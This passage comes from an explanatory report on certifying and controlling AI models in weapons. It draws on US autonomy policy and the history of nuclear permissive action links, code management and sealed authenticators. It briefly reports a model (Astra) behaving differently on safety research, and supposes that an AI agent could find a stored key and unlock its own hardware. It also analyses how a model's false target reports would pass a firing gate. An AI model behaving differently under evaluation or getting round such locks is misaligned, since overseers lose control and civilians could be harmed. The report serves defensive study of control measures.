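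A certificate for a model would thus prove less than one for nuclear software. It would show which file the verifiers examined and how that file behaved in their tests, but not how it would behave on untested inputs.

### New models within 30 days

The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants new models much faster than any nuclear program office could certify them. Its January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), requires the department's chief AI office to arrange for suppliers' latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The last part of nuclear certification alone takes about twice as long.

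The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. It sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it tells leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The 30-day target covers office work as well as combat, but the memorandum does not specify whether it applies to a model that selects targets.

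Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one command, which should start operating by October 2027. The Air Force's software manual bans continuous delivery for critical nuclear code, but the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* urges its leaders to dismantle barriers to AI.

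### The rules on retesting

The public rules for autonomous weapons predate this policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

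After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the directive requires further testing when someone changes it:

- Testers must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features, with automated tools where feasible.
- They must identify any new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one.
- A change in how the system moves between states may require new tests of the whole system.
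- If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, the weapon needs both senior approvals again.

These triggers suit software with a fixed list of states, such as searching, tracking and engaging. A new set of weights can change what the machine classifies as a tank without adding a state. The last trigger does cover algorithms, but the directive does not define "substantially", and the working group that advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval does so only on request. Outsiders can't easily check how the services apply the rule because the department has released little about specific weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

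The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing.

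Congress may settle part of this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defense bill that emphasizes human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the legislation would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The new board could not then waive those rules, because it can waive only requirements that are not in statute.

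### Speed or a frozen release

Updating a model quickly can have safety benefits as well as military ones. A frozen model keeps its known faults, and an enemy who has learned which decoys fool it can keep using them. For this reason, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly. Some faults appear only in use, and OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that gradual deployment had been worthwhile. A newer model may also behave better. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

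The case for freezing a model is that test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Three million clean trials of the old model are at most weak evidence about the new one. Astra supports this side of the argument too, because GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between safety research and other work. A force that upgraded from Sol to Astra for better compliance would have acquired a covert fault that its testers had no reason to look for in Sol.

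Thirty days may be enough for a model that drafts supply requests, where a person can correct a mistake. If a new model can release a weapon, it's hard to see how an independent team could design tests for its peculiarities in that time, let alone run them. The department could reasonably set different deadlines for the two, but the memorandum gives no sign that it intends to.

### A small certified gate

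The same machine may be able to have both fast updates and a frozen release. The force would leave the model uncertified for weapon release and instead certify a gate, a small separate device that must enable the weapon before it can fire. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a version of this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He would put the authority check outside the model, where an enemy who manipulates the model's inputs cannot reach it. The weapon would abort if authorization did not arrive in time. More dangerous actions would need more human involvement, so a drone might reposition itself freely but need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings.

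Suppose a drone carries a camera, an AI model and an explosive charge. The gate runs on its own processor and controls the only switch that can power the firing circuit. Before the mission, the commander signs an order that specifies the drone, a patrol area, one permitted target class ("armored vehicle") and an expiry time of 14:00. To request a strike, the model sends the gate the target's class and position. The gate checks the signature and the time, then checks whether the drone and target are inside the patrol area and whether the order permits the target's class.

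All this might take a few thousand lines of code. Analysts could fully cross-check the code, and the gate could then stay frozen for years while the model changed every month.

| What happens | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| The model requests a strike at 14:10 | Refuses |
| Wind has carried the drone out of its area | Refuses, if the gate has its own navigation |
| The model requests a strike on a "truck" | Refuses |
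| The model labels an ambulance "armored vehicle" | Permits the strike |
| The model gives a false position for a target outside the area | Permits the strike, if it has no other source for the position |
| The model misses a tank, or sees it and reports nothing | Nothing, because no request arrives |

The ambulance is the serious case because the gate checks only the class that the model assigned to the target. A gate that reads the model's target reports would also break the Air Force's partitioning rule. Only the checks on the order, the clock and the drone's own position can be wholly independent of the model.

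A second check of the target would help. The gate could have its own sensor and a small classifier, but the classifier would probably be another neural network, with the same certification problems on a smaller scale. The benefit also depends on how often the model and the classifier make the same errors. Suppose the model mistakes one ambulance in 100 for an armored vehicle, and the classifier mistakes one in 50. If the errors are independent, both are wrong about one ambulance in 5,000. If the two were trained on similar images and fail on the same ambulances, both could be wrong about one in 100, and the classifier would catch none of the model's errors. Simple physical measurements, such as length or radar reflection, are easier to certify but won't distinguish every ambulance from every troop carrier. A person could make the check instead, if shown the raw image and not just the model's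 label.

The gate also checks only one request at a time, but Oktenli points out that harm can come from a series of steps that each look permissible. And a drone can do damage without using its warhead or firing circuit, for example by flying into something.

Because the gate blocks strikes when the evidence is uncertain, an enemy could keep the weapons in a whole area from firing by continuously jamming navigation and radio links. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli accepts that enemies will try this but argues that firing on degraded evidence is no defense against jamming. He would let a drone that has lost permission to strike go on navigating, sensing and relaying data. He also warns that if one good position fix restores full permission when the signal returns, an enemy can influence when the drone may fire by jamming in short pulses. He would therefore withdraw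 permission at once and restore it only after the evidence has held up for some time or an operator has confirmed it.

He would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, including the sensor image, the target track and the version of the model. If any of these changed before the strike, the permission would lapse. A model update mid-mission would therefore cancel every pending strike the old model had requested, and the new model would need to submit new requests.

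## Permissive action links: locking a weapon until its use is authorized

In 1960 the United States began to deploy nuclear weapons more widely in Europe, some of them for its NATO allies' aircraft. American troops were supposed to keep custody of the weapons until the president released them. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the arrangements that December. At airfields in Germany and Turkey, American visitors found aircraft ready to take off with working nuclear bombs on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

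The visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* dates this story to a report written after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, puts Agnew on the committee's December 1960 trip as its scientific adviser.

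### From a safety switch to a lock

Earlier in 1960, engineers from Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of the nonnuclear parts of American warheads, had briefed Agnew on a new safety switch. Many warheads contained sensors that prevented arming until they detected the conditions of flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Such sensors could not work in demolition charges, which soldiers carried to the target on foot, so the Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only after it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. After the trip, Agnew realized that if the series were secret, the same switch could keep a weapon locked until someone sent the code.

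Three secret committees studied the idea over the next year or so. Some recommended no hardware because their members thought guards and procedures were enough. The engineers called the device a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive". Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia, saw the change as part of a bitter argument between civilians and the military over control of the weapons.

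President Kennedy settled the question of hardware on June 6, 1962, with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Attached to it was a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which listed four things a lock might do:

1. Stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle.
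4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive protection" against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorized use by troops. The locks could not fully protect a weapon that an enemy had captured. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, which needed more research.

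*Nuclear Command and Control* points out that Congress heard mostly about foreigners, while a deranged officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. But Wiesner ordered the list by technical difficulty, so its order doesn't show what worried him most. He also added that existing measures already dealt in part with the disturbed individual.

He also priced five programs. The smallest would cover Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for about $3 million. The largest would cover every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those on aircraft carriers in European waters, for about $23 million, and would be completed in August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over nearly everything else the government was building.

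### Why the military resisted

The officers' main objection was that a weapon that needs a code from headquarters is useless if the code doesn't arrive. Wiesner accepted that this was a real problem of communication and management, but he answered that the code could be kept at any level of command. If necessary, headquarters could give it to the American custodian at the site. The weapon would then be as ready as before, but also as poorly controlled.

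Officers also disliked having civilians force equipment on them, and some thought it was unreliable. Wiesner had judged the locks too simple to make the weapons less reliable, but the batteries and chargers that powered the unlocking equipment soon gave trouble. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to work with the troops to fix the problems and to pass design changes back to the laboratory. This calmed some of the anger, but officers were still accosting Stevens about PALs years later.

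The services eventually accepted the locks because they let commanders scatter weapons and still control their use. In a crisis, commanders want to scatter weapons because an enemy can destroy many at once if they are stored together. But scattered weapons have fewer guards and are easier to steal or capture. PALs reduced the risk that a stolen or captured weapon could be used, so commanders could scatter weapons and make the force harder to destroy.

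### From combination locks to Category F

Some early weapons had a simple mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, and nobody could insert the plug until the lock was removed. Category A, the first electromechanical PAL, sat inside the warhead, and a ground crew had to unlock it before launch. Aircrews could unlock Category B from a control box in the cockpit, so an aircraft could take off with its bombs still locked.

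Public sources differ on how many digits the codes have. The best evidence is a declassified list, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks*. The archive dates it to 1975, which is probably wrong because the list mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The list gives five digits for mechanical locks, where some later accounts give three or four, and four digits for Category A, where some give five. It omits Categories C and F, so the table relies on unofficial accounts for those two and for most of the last column.

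| Type | Weapons | Codes | Limits on tries and disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | Artillery shells, demolition charges, some short-range missiles | One, five digits | None known |
| Category A | Pershing missile | One, four digits | None known |
| Category B | Bombs | One, four digits | Limited tries on later models |
| Category C | Unclear; perhaps a late form of B | Six digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon |
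| Category D | Later bombs, Lance missile, newer artillery shells | Six, of six digits each | Limited tries; several ways to disable the weapon |
| Category F | Newer weapons | Twelve digits | Similar to D |

Any of the six codes in a Category D lock will permit arming. Commanders can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked by giving each group different codes. Twelve digits may be close to the practical limit for a typed code, because the weapons laboratories found that troops could not use longer ones under battlefield conditions.

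The PAL has always been separate from the switches that prevent accidents, although it was developed from one. Sandia used different hardware for each and put the engineers in different departments, because the two kinds of switch should operate at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way, whereas a PAL should unlock soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready.

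Crews do not always respect that difference. F-4 fighters on alert for NATO carried the B61-5 bomb but were too old to send its safety signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the safety switch as soon as the bomb was loaded, so the aircraft stood on alert in peacetime with one of the bomb's two safety features out of use.

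### A weapon that stops working

A long code does not protect a weapon if a thief can bypass the lock. In 1961 scientists at Livermore stopped trying to build an unbreakable lock and began work on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL. Sandia took over the project in 1963, and by 1964 the idea had proved workable. The laboratory then shelved the technology until a customer appeared, and weapons with Category D and F locks eventually used it. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

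The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) distinguishes two forms of this protection. With command disablement, someone deliberately activates a feature that disables critical parts of the warhead. An active protection system detects tampering and disables those parts automatically.

Sandia tested its locks by having people attack them, which the staff called "blackhatting". A National Security Agency facility tried for about two weeks to work out the code for a prototype of Wilkes's switch, and failed. John Kane, an engineer in Wilkes's own division, then succeeded. Stevens concluded that deep knowledge of a technology may matter more to an attacker than independence from its designers.

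This is in some tension with the Air Force's rule that software verifiers must have no ties to the developer. The rule protects against conflicts of interest, but an independent team that knows less than the developer may miss flaws that a colleague like Kane would find. Sandia later hired two outside contractors to attack its new designs, while insiders such as Kane continued to attack them too.

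### The odds of guessing a code

A four-digit lock on a weapon has 10,000 possible codes. If a thief has unlimited tries and each takes 30 seconds, trying every code takes about 83 hours, and finding the right one takes half that on average. A fifth digit raises the maximum to about 35 days. Such a lock only delays the thief, giving troops time to recover the weapon, but delay alone is enough to count as use control.

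Limiting the number of tries protects a lock far more than adding a fifth digit to its code. The real limits are not public, but if a lock allowed five tries, the chance of guessing a four-digit code would be 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000.

A six-digit lock has a million possible codes. If six of them are valid, each guess has a 6 in 1,000,000 chance of success, and five different guesses have a chance of about 30 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 33,000. With one valid code, the chance would be 1 in 200,000, so accepting six codes for convenience makes the lock six times easier to guess. Five guesses at a twelve-digit lock with six valid codes would have a chance of about 1 in 33 billion.

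All this applies to a single weapon. Small batches of weapons could share a code, but the engineers did not want every weapon to have the same one, because a technician who opened a weapon for maintenance might learn it. Suppose thieves took 100 weapons with the same four-digit code. With five guesses on each, 500 in all, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding the code. For six-digit locks that shared the same six codes, the chance would be about 1 in 330.

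A limit on tries also creates a new way to deny authorized use. If five wrong codes disable a weapon, a saboteur who can reach the keypad could enter five random numbers in a few minutes and put the weapon out of service until the factory repaired it.

### Weapons without locks

Kennedy's order took much longer to carry out than Wiesner had planned. During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after the memorandum, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs, although even the smallest of Wiesner's five programs included them. Washington had to rely on an order to the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without permission.

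In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, came into armed conflict. The US defense secretary then learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. A memorandum issued twelve years earlier had been meant to prevent this situation. The United States reportedly finished equipping its weapons with PALs by 1976, but that must include mechanical locks, because about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only those in 1981. Wiesner had recommended mechanical locks for certain bombs as an interim measure.

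For decades the US Navy mostly did without PALs at sea, reasoning that a submarine is hard to capture, carries no foreign custodians, and may be out of radio contact when the order comes. A launch instead required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. The Navy planned to add coded controls to its missile submarines in the late 1990s. On British submarines, the officers keep the material needed to arm the missiles in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that Britain feared a submarine might otherwise be unable to retaliate if an attack killed everyone who could send the code. The drawback is that the officers can fire without an outside code if they agree to do so.

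A weapon with a PAL is not always locked. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) report in *Right of Launch* that technicians unlock the PALs of land- and submarine-based missile warheads before mounting them on the missiles. A PAL therefore mainly protects a weapon in storage and transport, and other measures must prevent an unauthorized launch after the warhead is mounted. The Defense Department's 1996 manual describes separate coded systems for this purpose, one for the bombs and cruise missiles on bombers and another for land-based missiles.

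### The eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns one of these separate systems. Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman missile launch officer, according to the National Park Service. In a column reproduced in the blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he described telling Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, that the locks meant to prevent an unauthorized launch were in place, but everyone knew the combination was eight zeros. Blair wrote that McNamara angrily asked who had authorized that.

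Blair blamed the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. He wrote that it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about locks getting in the way of a wartime order. As part of their checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero.

When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the Air Force denied it and said that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

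Blair (2015) replied by citing Minuteman manuals and a Strategic Air Command history. The 1973 manual has the eight code switches set to zero "under normal conditions". In its launch checklist, a crew member turns a switch to enable the missiles without entering a code. The 1978 manual adds a step for entering one. The Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels in 1977. According to its history for that year, it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To make this safe, it had to remove the enabling code from the launch center, so that the crew could get the code only with a launch order.

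The command's history is the strongest evidence because it was written for internal use, long before the dispute. It shows that until 1977 the launch centers held everything needed to enable the missiles. It does not prove that the code was eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available, so the equipment may have stored a different code and the zeros may have been just the resting position of the dials. In that case the Air Force's denial would be literally true, and Blair would still be right that the crews did not need a code from outside.

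HuffPost raises the different objection that, even with the zeros, a launch required opening safes, verifying codes and turning two keys together. These steps would have made it very hard for an intruder to launch a missile, but they would have done less to stop the crew, who had the keys and could open the safes. A lock can prevent unauthorized use by the crew only if the code is kept away from them.

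### Locks for AI models

Several researchers have proposed similar locks for AI, mostly to enforce export controls or prevent dangerous training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites PALs as a precedent and suggests, as a speculative measure for extreme cases, chips that start a job only after several parties have signed it cryptographically. It describes a PAL as a lock that needs several people, which is slightly inaccurate because the lock only checks a code. Unlocking it takes two people only if the rules divide the code between them.

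A military can lock a model's weights or the chip that runs them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that only authorized chips can run the model and an oversight body decides whether to release the key. A drone could carry encrypted weights and receive the key with its orders. If an enemy captured the drone before the key arrived, the weights would look like random numbers.

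Other methods make the model work badly without the key. In *LLA* (2025), the key controls how the chip shuffles numbers during the model's calculations, and a wrong key badly degrades the results. This may be enough to protect a company's product from thieves, but it is a poor fit for a weapon, because a drone with the wrong key might still fly and misidentify targets, whereas a warhead with the wrong code does nothing. The "soft" locks in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) only make a model slower or less efficient on unauthorized hardware. They would not hinder someone who steals a whole drone, because the authorized hardware is inside it.

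Locks on the chip mostly work through licenses. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused license from a regulator. He estimates that chips with certain common security features could support this within a year, but warns that the design is open to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making such attacks harder by spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block checks the license independently and stops essential operations if it finds none. Each license request includes a new random number, so an old license can't be reused.

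Unlike a PAL code, a license can also run out. Missile launch codes stay valid after a strike until someone changes them, as Blair and colleagues point out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes keys that unlock a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a drone's model examines ten images a second on a two-hour mission, or 72,000 images. A license for 80,000 would cover the mission. If an enemy captured the drone after an hour, the model would stop after another 44,000 images, or about 73 minutes. But the model would also stop if the mission ran too long, possibly in the middle of a fight.

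### Copies and short codes

The biggest difference between a warhead and a model is that a model can be copied. A thief who gets the decrypted weights out of one drone can put them on any number of machines, while a thief who unlocks a warhead still has only one. Changing the codes on the rest of the fleet won't get the weights back. Giving every drone its own key doesn't help either, since each key decrypts the same weights.

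The weights must therefore never leave the chip in readable form, and the lock is only as good as the chip's protection against tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a security processor. This resembles a PAL's active protection, which removes the danger by disabling the warhead, except that a drone that erases its key protects only its own copy of the weights.

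Copying an encrypted file also makes its key easier to guess, because the thief can test keys on other computers for as long as he likes. A PAL can limit tries because the thief has to use the lock itself. If the file's key were a twelve-digit number, as in Category F, a computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in less than 12 days. At a trillion keys a second, trying every possible 128-bit key would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years. A random key of that length makes a limit on tries unnecessary, so a saboteur could no longer trigger a lockout by entering wrong codes. But people can't reliably type such a long key in battle, so a machine has to deliver it.

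A problem like the eight zeros could recur with drones. A commander who expects jamming will want the drones to start without a radio link, and the easiest way to allow that is to store the key on board. The lock then gives little protection against the unit that operates the drones or anyone who steals one.

Most of these locks also don't control which model runs. A licensed chip will run any model someone loads onto it. Encrypted weights are a bit better, since a key opens only files encrypted with it, but anyone with the key could encrypt a different model. The signed jobs proposed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* come closest to solving this. If the signatures covered the hashes of the weights and settings as well as the order to start, one check would confirm that the model and its settings are approved and that they may run now.

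Allies may object to such a lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning that even friendly countries might avoid chips that someone else can switch off. NATO members accepted PALs on weapons that already belonged to the United States, but a country that buys drones will expect to own them.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) adds that existing proposals guard against people who should not have the chip, but not against the model running on it. Unlike a warhead, which can't help anyone enter its code, an AI agent with access to the drone's other software might find a stored key and use it. The paper also considers a switch that shuts down a whole chip too drastic, because it stops everything else the chip is doing, which in a drone could include flying.

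A small certified gate would avoid this problem because it would lock only the firing circuit, much as a PAL blocks a bomb's arming circuits but not the aircraft carrying it. The weights would still need their own encryption, since a thief who couldn't fire the weapon could still copy the model.

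## Managing unlock codes and authenticating orders with sealed codes

A coded lock stops only people who don't have the code, and Minuteman crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to launch. Someone also has to generate each code, carry it to the weapon, load it, replace it and destroy the old copies, and the code can leak at any of these steps. If it is lost or garbled on the way, the weapon won't work when the president orders its use.

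A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction sets the general U.S. policy on "positive control material", a category that includes sealed authenticators. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply that policy to the Minuteman force and show outsiders in some detail how code management works.

### From generation to loading

The National Security Agency (NSA) supplies the codes for the Minuteman force. Strategic Command, which would direct a nuclear war, processes them and sends them to the missile bases. In Space Daily's *Updating The Code For Doomsday*, an officer who handled codes at one base described receiving six types over a fiber-optic link. The base's code staff then copied them onto various media for crews and mechanics to take to the field.

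Strategic Command's computer calculates check numbers from each squadron's code data, and the base's computer must verify them before anyone uses the data. Later, technicians load a code into the missile's decoder and obtain a verification number, which must match the one the base's computer calculated. Normally, nobody may mount the warheads until it does. The match lets the technicians confirm that the missile has the right code without reading the code itself.

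The Air Force also requires split knowledge, meaning that no one person has enough information to use a weapon. No individual, courier team or installation team may have simultaneous access to a combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal how to enable or launch a missile. Anyone who has seen the current codes, or had access to the computers while the codes were being prepared on them, needs an escort to enter a launch center or silo that contains codes.

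The public rules don't specify how to divide a code. Cutting it in half is a poor method, because someone who holds six digits of a twelve-digit code has only a million possibilities to try instead of a trillion. A better method uses random numbers. If the code is 482913, a machine picks a random number, say 739105, as the first share. It subtracts this from the code digit by digit, adding 10 wherever the result is negative, to get the second share, 753818. Adding the two shares digit by digit and ignoring the carried tens gives the code again. Each share alone fits all million possible codes equally well, so its holder can guess the code no better than someone with neither share. However, the code can't be recovered if either share is lost.

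A two-person team must control any device that holds readable codes until someone overwrites or destroys the codes, or new codes replace them.

### Recoding a weapon without seeing its code

By the mid-1990s, the equipment for managing PAL codes had accumulated over 30 to 40 years, and the military was struggling to maintain it. Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* (2002) reports that the system first became operational on November 30, 2001, for American weapons in Europe. It consisted of 14 custom products, nine of them software, with about 160,000 lines of code. A list of accomplishments from Sandia National Laboratories (2002) gives the number of products as 17, perhaps because different items were counted. The field equipment is the size of a small suitcase. Custodians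 use the system to store, change and track codes, and to lock, unlock and query the weapons.

The main improvement was encrypted recoding. When troops change a code without encryption, the new code exists in readable form somewhere between headquarters and the weapon, such as on a sheet of paper, a keypad or a cable. With the new kit and a modified B61 bomb, the code stays encrypted all the way. Sandia's public account doesn't go into the protocol, but a typical system of this kind would work as follows:

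1. Equipment at headquarters encrypts the new code with a key that the weapon also holds.
2. Technicians take the encrypted code to the weapon in the field kit.
3. A circuit inside the weapon decrypts the code and stores it.
4. The weapon sends back a reply showing that the change succeeded.

The technicians connect the cables and read the reply, but they never see the code. Anyone who steals the kit in transit gets an encrypted code that is useless without the weapon's key.

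Even with encryption, someone must keep the keys secret, and the system's 160,000 lines of code must work. A fault in that shared software could affect every weapon the system recodes, while a technician's mistake in copying a code from a sheet of paper affects only one.

### Changing the codes on 450 missiles

The Air Force changes the codes on its Minuteman missiles every year. Changing them regularly limits the damage from an unnoticed leak. If leaks are equally likely on any day of the year, a stolen code stays useful for six months on average.

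Until recently, people had to change the codes at every silo. Turner's *Code change by the numbers proves unity of Wing One* describes one such change at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which has 150 silos and 15 launch control centers. Planning began about eight months ahead. The codes arrived from Strategic Command several weeks before the change, and the crews practiced in a simulator. Teams then changed the codes at about ten silos a day, with roughly 12 hours of work at each silo. Each of the three squadrons took about five days.

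Post writes in *90 MXG completes ICU II* that each silo has its own code. She lists the teams that another base needed: ten to open the sites, four to change the codes, ten to provide security and two to carry the coded equipment. The teams total 72 to 86 people.

Two missile officers in a launch center can now change the codes remotely in one shift. Noffsinger's *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change* reports that the Air Force first did this across all 450 silos in 2024. The new method saved about 70,000 hours of work in four months. It also reduces a security risk by cutting the time silos stand open by 1,800 hours a year, or four hours per silo. But the upgrade program began in 2004, and mechanics first had to visit every silo to install new hardware.

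Remote code change creates a new risk, because an attacker who could imitate a launch center might try to change the codes on many missiles at once. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) describes Air Force hardware that connects by wire to classified systems, which are isolated from the internet and wireless networks. Crews who see signs of an unauthorized code change must immediately send a halt command.

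The upgrade also protects the codes through what a U.S. Air Force budget document calls an "irreversible transformation of launch/enable codes." This probably means that the missile stores only a scrambled version of each code, much as a well-designed website stores passwords. When a code arrives, the missile would scramble it the same way and compare the results. Someone who opened the missile and read its memory would then not find a usable code.

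A fleet also has a mix of old and new codes during a code change. Halfway through a manual change, 25 of a squadron's 50 missiles had the new codes. The safety rules allow a launch center to store one extra set of coded panels during a change, presumably so the crew can switch sets. A drone force will have the same problem when it changes its keys, and the problem will last longer if some drones are in storage or out of contact.

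### Sealed authenticators

To check that an order is genuine, crews use sealed authenticators, which troops call cookies. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy scholar, quotes a description of the Trident submarine system in Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010). Army and Navy veterans add their recollections in *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures* (2016). Details varied by service, but together the accounts give the following steps:

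1. An NSA machine stamps the same random letters and numbers on two plastic cards and seals each in foil. No person sees the code.
2. One card goes to the submarine or unit, and its twin goes to the headquarters that would send the order.
3. The unit keeps its cards in a safe with two locks. In Army units in Europe, an officer could open one lock and a sergeant the other.
4. To send an order, headquarters opens its card and includes the code in the message. In the Army's version, other characters in the message tell the unit which card to open.
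5. Two people at the unit open their card and compare it with the message.

Both officers on a Minuteman crew must authenticate an order before they start to enable or launch a missile. One of them may normally sleep on duty, but not while the authenticator container is unlocked with authenticators inside. The U.S. Department of Defense also puts people with access to sealed authenticators under the same reliability program as people who handle the weapons.

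A match is strong evidence that the sender had the twin card. If a card had six characters, each a letter or a digit, there would be 36<sup>6</sup> possible codes, and a forger's single guess would have about a one in 2.2 billion chance of being right. The foil shows whether someone has already opened the card. Because each card is used only once, an enemy who overhears the code can't use it in a later order.

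But the code on the card doesn't depend on the text of the order. An enemy who intercepted a genuine message, changed the target and passed it on with the same code would still produce a match. Other protections, such as encrypting the message, have to prevent this. A match also doesn't prove that the president gave the order. As Lewis points out, the code that reaches a submarine comes from Strategic Command and differs from the president's own. If the two codes were the same, a captain could learn the president's code by opening a card.

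Lewis sees an advantage in having people compare the codes by eye, since an enemy could hack a computer that compared them. Congress seems to have a similar worry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a recent defense law includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

### The president's missing card

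The president also has a card, known as the biscuit, with codes that identify him to the military. According to General Hugh Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, officials discovered around 2000 that Bill Clinton's card had been missing for months. In Shelton's account in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, a Defense Department official went to the White House every 30 days to look at the codes and replaced them every four months. On one visit, an aide said Clinton had the codes with him but was in an urgent meeting, and the official agreed to check the following month. A different official came that time, got the same answer and also left without seeing the codes.

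When the time came to replace the codes, the aide admitted that neither he nor the president had them. The department issued new ones within minutes. It also changed the rule so that the official must now wait until he sees the codes himself, however busy the president is.

Shelton was in a position to know, but his date is approximate and other accounts differ. Robert Patterson, one of Clinton's military aides, wrote that the president himself had lost the codes. Patterson seems to place the loss in January 1998, but Lewis is wary of his book because of its errors. Shelton thinks the two accounts may describe the same incident. In older stories, Jimmy Carter sent his card to the cleaners in a suit, and Ronald Reagan's card went missing in the hospital after he was shot in 1981. Lewis treats these stories as lore, much of it from sensational memoirs.

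Lewis also doubts Shelton's claim that a launch would have been impossible without the card. The president's codes show that he has authorized an order, but they do not unlock the weapons. Senior officials could have sent an order without them, though they would have exceeded their authority and their subordinates would probably have objected. The card's quick replacement partly supports Lewis, because the system could recover from the loss. But someone had to notice the loss first, and a president who needed the card during an attack would have had few minutes to spare.

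The monthly checks failed because the officials accepted the aide's word that the card existed. The problem surfaced only at the replacement, done every four months, when someone had to hand over the old card. Replacing codes on a schedule can therefore also serve as an inventory check, if the old ones must be returned.

A digital key can't be returned in the same way, since its holder might keep a copy. But headquarters can test whether a drone has its key without relying on a status report. Headquarters sends the drone a new random number, the drone signs it with its private key, and headquarters checks the signature. A drone that has lost its key can't sign the number, and a signature recorded from an earlier test won't match it. The test doesn't reveal whether someone else has a copy of the key, so the force would still have to change keys on schedule.

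### Orders to install or withdraw a model

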